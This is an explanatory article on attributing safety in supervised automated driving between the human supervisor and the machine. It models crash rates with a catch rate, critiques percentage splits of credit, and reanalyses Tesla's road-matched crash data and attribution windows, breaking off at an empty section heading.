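# Human supervision in automated driving and how to attribute safety to the driver or the machine

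## Supervised driving and its two sources of safety

In supervised driving, a machine steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a person watches the road and corrects the machine's mistakes. This supervisor may be the car's owner, a professional test driver, someone riding along in a robotaxi or someone at a screen in an operations centre. The practice is already common. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the carmaker's bid for approval in Europe, reports that owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with its system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

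Safety on supervised miles has two sources. The machine avoids hazards by driving well, and the supervisor catches some of its mistakes. A crash count reflects the combined effect of both, so an analyst cannot tell from the count alone how well the machine drives or how much the supervisor contributes.

### Who does what

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, provides the common vocabulary and sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. It is based on the idea of a "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever happens on the road. This task does not include choosing a destination.

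A Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously. The driver watches for objects and events, responds to those the system misses, and overrides it when it does something wrong. The driver is needed because, under SAE International's definition, a Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some events. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, states more bluntly that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

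Driverless operation is driving with nobody in the car able or expected to take over. It is usually Level 4, in which the machine does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, calls its driverless service "rider-only". Level 3 lies between supervised and driverless driving. The machine does all the driving for a while, and the person need not watch but must take over when the car signals.

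The manufacturer assigns a system's level, which expresses the intended division of roles, and no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, and SAE International warns against reading them as grades of skill. A "role" is the part that the design expects someone to play, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. Likewise, a test car that its maker is developing for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver watches it and stands ready to intervene, much as a Level 2 driver does.

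Tesla relies on this reading when it classifies its own system as Level 2, saying that the level describes responsibility rather than technological capability. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) goes further and describes supervised systems of this type as designed to carry out 100% of the driving task to the destination. Taken literally, that cannot be right for Level 2, where part of the task belongs to the driver by definition. But both descriptions can fit the same trip when the machine does everything the trip happens to require and the driver still has a duty to watch. A level therefore identifies who was supposed to catch an error, but not how many errors there were or whether anyone caught them.

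### Four kinds of supervisor

Owners have the least preparation. They may have read the manual or watched the maker's instructions, but nobody has tested them on either. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the owner's job as watching the road, understanding what the car is doing and taking control instantly when it hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. The owner's hands and feet are close to the controls, but the error determines how much time there is to react. Often the car fails without sounding an alarm, which researchers call a silent failure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* staged one in a driving simulator, where the car headed for a motorcycle and hit it unless the driver acted.

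A trained safety driver sits in the same seat and uses the same controls as an ordinary owner, but supervises as a job, with special training and operating procedures. The car's technology is still immature, so the safety driver has every reason to expect mistakes. This difference matters when a company offers test results as evidence about a consumer product. Tesla, for example, cites more than 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet in eight European countries. Those miles are evidence about the system under an engineering driver's supervision, and an ordinary owner may supervise it less well.

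On-board monitors ride in a robotaxi without driving it. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that when Tesla opened its pilot service in Austin in June 2025, the safety driver sat in the passenger seat. That seat has no pedals or steering wheel. J3016 calls someone in this position who can still operate the car by other means a "remote driver", although the person is inside the car. What a monitor can prevent depends on the controls the company provides. A stop button works only when stopping helps, so it is of little use once the car has pulled out in front of a lorry.

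SAE International distinguishes between two jobs covered by the term "remote operator". A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice while the machine does all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant has time to think because the car is stopped. But this help starts when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, so an assistant who waits for requests will not catch an error that the machine has not detected. Some operators watch more actively. In the Austin pilot, remote staff could observe the cars and potentially intervene, though anyone working over a video link sees the road slightly late.

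Training for remote assistants is only now becoming standardized. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published a voluntary best practice that covers qualification, recurrent and remedial training, and ways to measure performance (AVSC, 2026).

For owners, a driver monitoring system does much of the enforcement by checking for signs that the person is paying attention. Tesla's system uses a cabin camera and a steering-wheel force sensor, issues escalating warnings, and slows the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. Such a system can observe the driver's eyes and hands more easily than it can detect whether the driver has understood what the car is about to do.

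### A near-miss that counts as a safe mile

In an invented but ordinary case, a car with its Level 2 system on waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. Another car is approaching at 45 miles per hour, about 60 metres away, so it will arrive in three seconds. The turning car needs nearly four seconds to clear the oncoming lane, which begins three metres ahead of its bumper.

At zero seconds the machine starts to pull out into a gap that is too small. Half a second later the driver notices the movement and the approaching car. At 1.2 seconds the driver's foot reaches the brake, which also switches the system off, and at 1.5 seconds the car has stopped about a metre and a half short of the lane. At three seconds the other car goes by, and its driver may not have noticed anything. The supervising driver then completes the turn by hand and switches the system back on.

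When a supervising driver brakes in time to prevent a collision after the machine makes a dangerous mistake, there is no police report or insurance claim. There is also no crash to report to the federal authorities. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) quotes the American reporting order for automated driving systems, which covers physical impacts that cause damage, injury or death. The car's own log may record the braking and the disengagement (the switch from automated to manual control), but the crash statistics include neither. If the trip was six miles long, it adds roughly six miles and no crash to the total, so the published joint crash rate (crashes per million miles with the system on and a person supervising) falls slightly despite the machine's mistake.

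If the driver had braked one second later, the car would have stopped with its nose well inside the oncoming lane just before the other car arrived. The two would probably have collided, with the system still in use or only just off. The machine's decision to pull out is the same in both versions, and only the timing of the driver's braking differs.

In the first version, too, the machine might have noticed its error if the driver had not braked, or the other driver might have swerved. An intervention, meaning any action by the supervisor that overrides or corrects the machine, shows that a person was worried enough to act, but it does not prove that a crash was coming.

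Other sources record events of this kind. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, for instance, used real-world videos to study situations that automated driving handled badly and how drivers responded.

### Machine right or wrong, human right or wrong

The near-miss is one of four combinations, because the machine and the human can each be right or wrong. The machine counts as right if its chosen course would stay safe without correction. The human counts as right if they are watching, act when the machine needs correcting, and otherwise leave it alone.

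| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | The person watches and leaves a sound manoeuvre alone. Recorded as a safe mile. | The person is looking away and the machine deals with the hazard: a safe mile. Or the person overrides a sound manoeuvre and hits something: a crash. |
| Machine wrong | The person brakes or steers in time. Recorded as a safe mile. | The person misses the error or acts too late. Recorded as a crash, unless luck or another road user prevents it. |

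A safe mile can fall in any of the four boxes, so a long run of safe miles could come from a machine that rarely errs or from a worse machine supervised by vigilant people.

The machine deserves credit in the upper right box, as when traffic ahead stops suddenly while the driver is reading a message and the car brakes by itself. Tesla names the machine's "consistent attention" among the reasons for its low collision rates, and the machine does have the advantage of not being distracted by a phone. How much credit it deserves depends on what the driver would have done with the system off. The system makes a driver safer if they would have read the message anyway, but if they picked up the phone only because the car was steering, it protected them from a danger it had helped create. Crash records don't show which of these happened, and the evidence on how automation affects attention needs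 separate treatment.

Needless takeovers belong in the same category. Suppose the car moves slightly left to give a parked van more room. The driver mistakes this for a drift out of the lane, jerks the wheel to the right and hits the van. Jerking the wheel switched the system off, so a human was driving at the moment of impact. One analyst will count this as a manual crash, while another, who counts any crash within a few seconds of the system being on, will attribute it to the machine. Neither set of figures will record that the machine's original path was safe. One could still fault the design, because a car whose movements alarm its supervisor makes bad corrections more likely.

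When the driver and the system both fail, the crash is at least visible. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida and a 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as perception failures that escalated while the driver remained unaware of the hazard. The Florida driver owned his car, but the Tempe driver was a paid safety driver, so training and employment do not guarantee that a driver will catch the system's error. Failing to catch an error is also different from causing it, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects to holding drivers accountable for system failures that they may not fully understand.

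### Three decisions that depend on the answer

An owner deciding whether to switch the system on needs to compare the safety of driving by hand with the safety of supervising the system on the same roads. The machine's skill without supervision is of little use for this decision, since the owner will be in the car either way. But a fleet's average crash rate reflects average supervision, and an owner who supervises less carefully than most should not expect to match it.

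Regulators decide whether to approve a system as driver assistance. In countries that follow the United Nations vehicle rules, Regulation 171 governs advanced Level 2 systems. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the regulation leaves responsibility with the driver and ensures constant driver monitoring. Tesla wants exemptions from parts of it, including one that would let the car begin manoeuvres on its own even when the monitoring system has detected an inattentive driver or issued a warning. To judge that request, a regulator needs to know how much of the observed safety came from drivers paying attention.

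Tesla argues that its system should not be assessed on manoeuvres alone, because driver takeovers, monitoring and education also contribute to the result. This is reasonable for a product that will always have a driver. But Tesla also concedes by this argument that the collision figures measure the driver and the system together, so they cannot be used unadjusted as figures for the system alone.

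Companies running robotaxis must decide whether to remove the human supervisor, and they are making that choice city by city. In August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be operating fully autonomously. For Dallas, Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cites Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report, which counts 608,130 miles with no safety monitor between January 22 and October 18. In California, by contrast, every car in Tesla's ride-hailing service has a human safety driver, and the state treats the service as a chauffeured one, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

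Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that rider-only service allows the system to be evaluated without the confounding effect of a human who can take control. But a company accumulates rider-only miles only after it has decided to remove the supervisor. Before then, it has mainly supervised miles, from which it must estimate the machine-alone crash rate, or how often the system would crash if nobody intervened.

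## Deciding which safety question to ask

Both a company that wants to remove the supervisor and an owner who will stay in the driver's seat might ask whether the system is "safer", but only the company needs the crash rate of the machine alone. "Safer" can refer to three different comparisons, and a figure for one can badly mislead someone who needs another.

| Question | Rates to compare | Who needs the answer |
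|---|---|---|
| Joint | Joint crash rate against manual crash rate (crashes per million miles with a person driving and the system off) | An owner deciding whether to switch the system on; a regulator approving driver assistance |
| Machine-alone | Machine-alone crash rate against manual crash rate | A company or regulator deciding whether the car may drive with nobody in it |
| Supervisor | Machine-alone crash rate against joint crash rate | Anyone deciding how to train, monitor, seat or staff supervisors |

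The supervisor question comes up whenever supervision costs money. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) estimates how many human operators are needed to supervise imperfect automated vehicles merging onto interstate highways across a county. It also shows that supervision scales better when connected cars cooperate and when operators pool their work over larger regions. A company would pay for those operators only if they prevented crashes the cars would otherwise have had.

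Some decisions require answering more than one safety question. Whether to approve Tesla's system as driver assistance depends mostly on how safe the driver and system are together. But Tesla also wants an exemption for manoeuvres begun despite an inattention warning, and that decision depends on how much the driver's supervision adds to safety. Tesla reports that drivers received a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. This is evidence that drivers are usually attentive, but the exemption concerns that 2.5%, which is nearly 13 million lane changes. A regulator would want to know how often drivers catch errors during those lane changes, which a fleet-wide average can't show.

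People have confused the joint and machine-alone questions since the early days of road testing. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) notes that early test fleets' mileages did not represent unassisted driving, because test drivers supervised the cars closely and had to intervene to prevent hazardous situations. It cites Smith's calculation that a car would need to drive 725,000 representative miles without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver, or 300 million miles for fatal crashes alone. Smith specified that the car must drive these miles "without human assistance", so supervised miles do not count.

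### The joint crash rate, term by term

A simple model for counting errors connects the three questions, though it is not an established result. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles with supervisors, and the machine makes 20 errors that would each end in a crash if nobody intervened. The supervisors correct 18 in time and miss two.

Let e be the rate of such errors, and let c be the catch rate, the share of them that the supervisor corrects in time. Here e is 2 per million miles and c is 0.9, so the missed errors cause e(1 − c) = 0.2 crashes per million miles.

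Supervised cars also crash in other ways. Some crashes happen because the supervisor intervened wrongly, as when a driver jerks the wheel away from a sound path and hits a parked van. Call their rate w. Others would happen whoever was in charge. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* gives the example of a car that is waiting at a traffic signal, boxed in by the queue, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Call the rate of crashes that neither party could prevent x. Adding the three gives:

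Joint crash rate = e(1 − c) + w + x

Now take the supervisor away and leave everything else as it was. Nobody catches the machine's errors, so all of them end in crashes. Nobody makes a wrong intervention either, so w disappears, while x stays the same:

Machine-alone crash rate = e + x

The supervisor adds the difference between the two rates, ec − w. This is positive only if the supervisor prevents more crashes than they cause. A better machine has a lower e, which leaves fewer errors to catch, but drivers may keep making needless corrections at the same rate. If they do, a person with access to the controls would at some point make the car more dangerous.

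"Leave everything else as it was" is a large assumption. Owners choose where to switch the system on, and many will take over before a junction they don't trust it with. So e includes only errors on roads where people were willing to let the machine drive. A car with nobody in it also has to handle those junctions, so its crash rate could be higher than e + x.

The catch rate, c, isn't a fixed property of a person, either. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) separates a driver's gaze from their understanding of the situation, their intention to step in and their ability to steer or brake, and notes that these develop at different rates. The car's prompts can change them too. Feng is writing about conditional automation, where the driver may be watching a film until the car asks for help, but the distinction applies just as well to a Level 2 driver who gets no request at all. So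 c is an average over many people, moments and kinds of error. The formula holds exactly for a past period, since c is the number of errors caught divided by the number made. Using it for a prediction requires assuming that future supervisors will catch the same share of errors.

### One record fits very different machines

Suppose the joint crash rate is 0.20 per million miles, the manual rate is 0.40, and w and x are zero for now. The incidence rate ratio, which is the joint rate divided by the manual rate, is then 0.5. These are round numbers, but the ratio is realistic. Tesla compares its supervised system with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, and reports ratios of 0.31 to 0.60 for major collisions, depending on the type of road.

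The joint question is then easy to answer, because supervised cars crash half as often. For the machine alone, the formula rearranges to e = 0.20 / (1 − c), so the answer depends entirely on the catch rate, c.

| Catch rate | Machine-alone crash rate, per million miles | Compared with a human driver at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | The same |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5 times worse |
| 0.99 | 20 | 50 times worse |

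Every row produces the same joint crash rate of 0.20. More supervised miles would make that estimate more precise, but they would not help an analyst choose between the rows because they provide no information about the catch rate, c. The analyst has to measure c separately or find some other way to count the errors that supervisors corrected.

In this example, the machine alone would be safer than the human driver only if the catch rate were below 0.5. Anyone who cites the record as proof that the car is ready to drive by itself therefore assumes that supervisors miss more than half of the errors that would cause a crash if uncorrected. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a company's praise for its drivers' attentiveness.

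When supervisors catch nearly every error, a small mistake in measuring c greatly changes the estimate of the machine-alone rate. With a joint crash rate of 0.20, a catch rate of 0.98 implies a machine-alone rate of 10, and 0.99 implies 20, so an error of one percentage point can double or halve the estimate. For the same reason, the joint crash rate can stay the same even when the machine changes. If a software update halves e from 20 to 10 while drivers become slightly less attentive and their catch rate falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the joint crash rate remains 0.20.

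San Francisco offers a real but rough example. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Uber drivers there had 15.5 crashes per million miles and that supervised test cars from four companies had 15.7. Without a driver, Waymo's cars had 14.1 and Cruise's had 58.6 or 63.9, depending on the permit. (These rates are far higher than 0.20 because they include minor crashes.) The supervised figure pools Waymo and Cruise with two other firms, so subtracting it from Cruise's driverless rate would not show how much Cruise's safety drivers contributed. The driverless rates also rest on only 14, 27 and 17 crashes, and Chen and Shladover consider the samples too small to support conclusions. Still, no one could have known from the supervised figure alone which of these driverless results to expect.

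Setting x to zero may overstate the machine-alone crash rate. If half of the 0.20 came from crashes that nobody in the car could have prevented, a catch rate of 0.9 would imply a machine-alone rate of 1.1 instead of 2. That is still nearly three times the manual rate. x may well be large in city traffic, since Chen and Shladover found that the automated car was standing still in about half of the 145 supervised crashes they examined. Not all of those crashes belong in x, though, because a car that stops abruptly for no good reason may have helped cause the collision.

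### Why there is no percentage split

Once people accept that the driver and the machine both contribute to safety, they tend to ask for each one's share, such as 30% for the machine and 70% for the driver. The obvious method is to measure the marginal contribution of each, which is how much the crash rate rises without the driver or without the machine.

In the row with a catch rate of 0.9, removing the machine means the person drives by hand and the rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40, so the machine's marginal contribution is 0.20. Removing the person means the machine drives alone and the rate rises from 0.20 to 2.0, so the person's marginal contribution is 1.8.

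It is tempting to add these up and announce that the human deserves 90% of the credit. But suppose another owner is a worse driver, with a manual rate of 0.80, who supervises exactly as well as the first. The machine's contribution rises to 0.60 and its "share" from 10% to 25%, although neither the machine nor the supervision has changed. The two numbers have different baselines. The machine's 0.20 is what an owner gains by switching the system on instead of driving by hand, while the human's 1.8 is what a company would lose by removing the supervisor. Both are useful, but their sum doesn't measure anything. (It happens to equal the machine-alone rate here, which is an accident of the round numbers.)

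Cooperative game theory has a standard tool for dividing a joint result, the Shapley value. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, works out what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. With a driver and a machine there are only two orders, but both of them start from a car that has neither. Call that car's crash rate N. The machine lowers the rate from N to 2.0 if it joins first and from 0.40 to 0.20 if it joins second. The human lowers it from N to 0.40, or from 2.0 to 0.20. Averaging gives:

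Machine's share = (N − 1.8) / 2

Human's share = (N + 1.4) / 2

The percentages depend on N, which has no natural meaning. If N is 10, the machine gets 42% of the credit and the human 58%, but if N is 1,000, each gets almost exactly half. A parked car covers no miles, so it has no crash rate per mile. A moving car with nobody steering would hit something within a few hundred metres, which puts N in the millions and makes the split 50–50 for any competent driver and machine.

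*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) sets out the formal properties of marginal contribution and the Shapley value. Marginal contributions can add up to more than the total blame to be divided. The Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly the total, treats equal contributors equally, and bases each party's share on its marginal contributions alone, so that a larger contribution never earns a smaller share. However, it can assign a party more blame after that party performs better, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to reward improvement.

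Triantafyllou and colleagues' version avoids the need for an empty car by comparing what each party did with the best it could have done and dividing up the shortfall. In the example, a perfect supervisor would have brought the crash rate from 0.20 to zero, and so would a perfect machine. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of 0.20, which is the whole shortfall, and the Shapley value assigns 0.10 to each. This is well defined, but it splits the shortfall equally in every row of the table above, whether the supervisor catches 50% of the errors or 99%.

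One could object that no supervisor can catch every error, since some leave no time to react. If the best achievable catch rate is 0.95, the human's share of the shortfall drops to 0.05 and the machine's rises to 0.15. The split then depends on a judgement about how much one can reasonably expect of a supervisor. Either way, the method only divides blame for crashes that happened. Before a company removes the supervisor, it needs to know about the crashes the supervisor prevented, and the method doesn't divide credit for those.

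Intuition cannot reliably replace a formula. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that when only the human or only the machine makes an error, people blame whichever one erred. When both make errors while sharing control, people blame the machine less. Every crash counted in e(1 − c) follows a machine error that the supervisor failed to correct. If that failure looks like a human error, the public is likely to blame the machine less for the crash.

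### Responsibility as a share of decisions

There is published work on putting a number on the human's part, but it measures something else. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human responsibility as the person's unique share in determining which action the combined system takes. They use entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about something. If Z is the action taken, then:

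Human responsibility = (uncertainty about Z that remains once everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose is known) / (total uncertainty about Z)

A value of 0 means that the machine's variables completely determine the action, so the person's presence makes no difference. A value of 1 means that the machine has no influence.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system in which a machine classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person makes the final decision. The person's share depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. It falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. These figures assume that the machine is set to weigh mistakes the same way the person does. If the two weightings differ widely, the person relies less on the machine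 and has a larger share. The person always has full authority to override the machine, but a rational person has little reason to do so.

Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties someone holds, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. A Level 2 driver has the whole duty to supervise, but that duty is not evidence of how many crashes the driver prevents. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) warns that designers may include humans merely to satisfy regulators, with no real benefit to performance. It also reports that people's sense of their own responsibility depended mainly on how capable they thought the system was, and less on what they actually contributed. Asking supervisors how much they help is therefore a poor way to estimate the catch rate.

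The measure can't replace the catch rate either, because it doesn't depend on the consequences of each decision. Suppose a car chooses between going and waiting, each half the time, and a supervisor reverses one choice in 10,000, equally often in either direction. The action has one bit of uncertainty, and about 0.0015 bits remain once the machine's choice is known, so the human's responsibility is roughly 0.15%. But if those reversals correct nine out of every ten errors that would have ended in a crash, the catch rate is 0.9 and removing the supervisor would multiply such crashes by ten.

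The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave in a statistically stable way, but software updates, learning and fatigue all disrupt that stability. It leaves out time as well, which is a serious limit when a driver has about a second to brake. Douer and Meyer acknowledge both limits.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a follow-up by Douer and Meyer (2023), covers events that have already happened. When many similar events are on record, they can calculate the person's average share of responsibility as before. A single crash supplies only one value of each variable, which is not enough to calculate an entropy, so they propose two other measures for single events. The first is how much the person's understanding of the situation came from their own observations rather than from the system. The second is how reasonable the chosen action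 was compared with the best one available. These measures could help an inquiry into a particular crash, but they can't be used to derive a fleet's machine-alone crash rate.

### What Tesla and Waymo's researchers disagree about

Tesla wants to count the human supervisor's work when assessing safety, and its European filing calls it a "fundamental mischaracterization" to judge its system on manoeuvres alone. Scanlon and colleagues, the Waymo researchers, want to exclude that work. They treat the available human as a confounder, meaning something that affects the result and so hides the effect being measured.

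Tesla is right on the joint question. A machine that would crash five times as often as a human driver on its own can still halve the crash rate when people supervise it well, as in the row with a catch rate of 0.9. A regulator who looked only at the machine would reject a product that made the roads safer. Tesla's own manoeuvre tests show why it wants a broader assessment. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests on fixed European routes, so it failed more than 70. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical, and an attentive driver could presumably have dealt with most of them.

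Waymo's researchers are right about how to assess the machine alone. Nobody will be in the driver's seat of a robotaxi, so crashes that a safety driver prevented during testing are evidence against the machine, even though they never appear in the crash record. Researchers outside the company make the same choice when they assess the machine alone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, uses only driverless operation for the automated cars.

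Scanlon and colleagues place their work in a tradition of safety research that includes studies of seatbelts, airbags and electronic stability control, and this history supports both sides. Researchers studying stability control compare drivers who have it with drivers who don't. They have no reason to subtract the driver's skill, because they want to know how much the technology helps people who drive. A Level 2 system also has a driver for as long as it remains Level 2, so the driver is part of the product. The driver becomes a confounder when someone uses the results to predict how the car will behave alone.

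Each company prefers the question that suits its business. Tesla has billions of supervised miles, and Waymo runs a driverless service. That is a reason to check their figures carefully, but it doesn't make either argument wrong. Using a figure from one question to answer the other is a mistake. A critic who says that owners are in danger because the machine alone would crash five times as often is ignoring the supervisor, and so is a promoter who says that the car can drive itself because supervised cars crash half as often. Tesla has to be particularly careful to keep the two questions separate because it now also runs robotaxis without safety monitors.

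Waymo's position is also complicated, because a driverless car may still have human help. Chen and Shladover note that remote human assistants monitored the driverless cars in their data. A rider-only crash rate therefore measures the machine together with whatever support the company gives it. This is the right figure for judging the service as it runs today, but if the company later asks each assistant to monitor twice as many cars, it will need to know how many crashes the assistants were preventing.

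Tesla's fleet comparisons do not settle the joint question either. Tesla describes them as observational and says that they do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving situation. Drivers may switch the system on when the road is easy and drive themselves when it is not. If so, part of the gap between 0.20 and 0.40 would be due to driving conditions rather than to the driver or the machine.

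## Comparing crash rates with the system on and off

To find out whether supervised driving is safer than driving by hand, an analyst divides the joint crash rate by the manual crash rate. The division is easy. Most of the work lies in making sure that both rates describe the same kind of crash, on similar roads, with similar people at the wheel. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define a crash so that it means the same thing whether the system is on or off.
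2. Set the attribution window, the number of seconds before impact within which the system must have been on for a crash to count as its own.
3. Count the miles driven in each mode over the same dates.
4. Match the roads.
5. Match the drivers, the cars and the conditions, such as weather, light and traffic.
6. State the uncertainty.

Tesla's European dossier has enough detail for a reader to work through most of these steps by hand. One of its studies covers North America from January to October 2025. It compares Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

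### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla takes its definition of a collision from American federal rules. In a "major" collision, the car fires an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. In a "minor" one, nothing fires but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The cars record both automatically, and Tesla counts them regardless of who was at fault.

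This definition doesn't depend on anyone calling the police, but it misses some serious crashes. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h, so the collision may not register. Tesla acknowledges on its methodology page that some fatal crashes are hard to detect because of the type of object struck. Missing them in both modes does not necessarily bias the comparison, but the resulting ratio mostly reflects collisions with other vehicles and solid objects. An analyst can't use it to judge how well the system protects pedestrians.

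Tesla counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. That includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment or the system switched itself off.

### Matching the roads

With FSD on, Tesla's cars had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, a joint crash rate of 0.20 per million. In manual driving, they had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or 0.51 per million. The incidence rate ratio is 0.39, an apparent reduction of 61%.

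Part of that comes from where people use the system. Highways account for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles, and major collisions are nearly five times as likely per mile on residential streets as on highways. We can correct for this by applying the manual crash rate on each class of road to the miles FSD drove there. This gives the number of crashes to expect if FSD's miles had been as risky as manual miles on the same class of road.

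| Road class | FSD collisions | FSD miles (millions) | Manual rate per million | Expected at the manual rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.213 | 257 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 201 | 0.459 | 92 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 0.760 | 321 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 0.999 | 82 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |
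| All | 382 | 1,912 | 0.507 | 753 | 0.51 after matching |

The total is 382 collisions against about 753 expected (the rows are rounded, so they do not quite add up). The ratio rises from 0.39 to 0.51, so the reduction is now 49%. Weighting the classes by the manual fleet's mix of roads instead gives almost the same ratio, 0.52.

The interval for each class depends mainly on the number of FSD collisions. A count of n crashes is uncertain by about 2/√n, which is 37% for the 29 collisions on arterial roads and 10% for all 382. The combined ratio therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.56. This interval covers only chance, so it can be narrow even when the ratio is wrong because the analyst matched on the wrong factors.

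Small counts also mean that anyone who compares enough road classes and months will find some trends that look favourable or alarming. On local roads, FSD's rate was 0.24 collisions per million miles in the first quarter of 2025, based on four collisions, and 1.16 in October, based on 15. The October rate was slightly above the manual rate of 1.03 that month. Tesla reports that major collision rates fell from 2024 to 2025 on every class of road except highways, but only the fall on urban collectors, from 0.67 to 0.38, is statistically significant.

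### How road matching changed an earlier Tesla claim

Before FSD was widely available, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, which drivers used mainly on freeways. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports from July 2018 to March 2021. In Tesla's figures, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower than with manual driving and active safety features. After Goodall controlled for freeway use, the difference fell to 10%.

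Tesla had not published its mileage by type of road, so Goodall took it from a study of 28 instrumented cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers in that study did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of their manual miles. Goodall took the difference in risk from a separate study of about 3,500 American drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

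In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. Freeways made up 93% of those miles, and the crash rate on other roads is taken to be 2.01 times the freeway rate, f. Then 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f is about 22.3. Nationally, 28% of driving is on freeways, and on that mix Autopilot's rate would be 0.28f + 0.72 × 2.01f, or about 38.6. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving was already close to the national mix. Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was therefore 51% lower than the manual rate before the correction and 22% lower after it. In two of the 11 quarters, Autopilot's corrected rate was higher than the manual rate.

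Goodall's correction also has weaknesses. The instrumented cars drove mostly around Boston in or before early 2018, some roads with a 55 mph limit are not freeways, and the crash definitions in the two datasets don't match exactly. But Tesla's newer figures don't need these approximations, because the company now publishes miles and collisions by road class. Correcting for road type also changes the newer figure less, from 61% to 49%, because owners use FSD on a much wider range of roads than they did Autopilot.

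### Choosing the attribution window

Tesla's five-second window is controversial. Under a standing order, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of Tesla's November 2025 safety report, Koopman argues that a driver facing an unexpected hazard can take much longer than five seconds to respond. In his view, the shorter window leaves out crashes that FSD contributed to and makes the system look safer.

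Tesla defends the five-second window by saying it allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. The left-turn near-miss described earlier would fall well within that window, since the driver needed only 1.2 seconds to reach the brake. A harder case is a car that has drifted into the wrong lane before a junction. The driver takes over, spends ten seconds trying to get back across, and hits someone. Tesla counts that as a manual crash, although the machine created the problem.

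A longer window, by contrast, can count crashes that the system may have had little to do with. If an owner leaves the highway, switches the system off, drives by hand for 25 seconds and hits a bollard, a 30-second rule counts that as a system crash. Thirty seconds suits a regulator who wants to hear about every crash that might be relevant, but calculating a rate with that window requires adjusting the miles to match. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, and if crashes in that half-mile count against the system, the half-mile should be included in the system's mileage.

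Based on the table, a longer window would have to move about 350 of the 12,668 manual collisions (2.8%) into FSD's column to bring the matched ratio to 1. That would nearly double FSD's count. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many manual collisions happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last on, but Tesla could show how much the window matters by publishing the ratio for windows of 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

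### Easy miles

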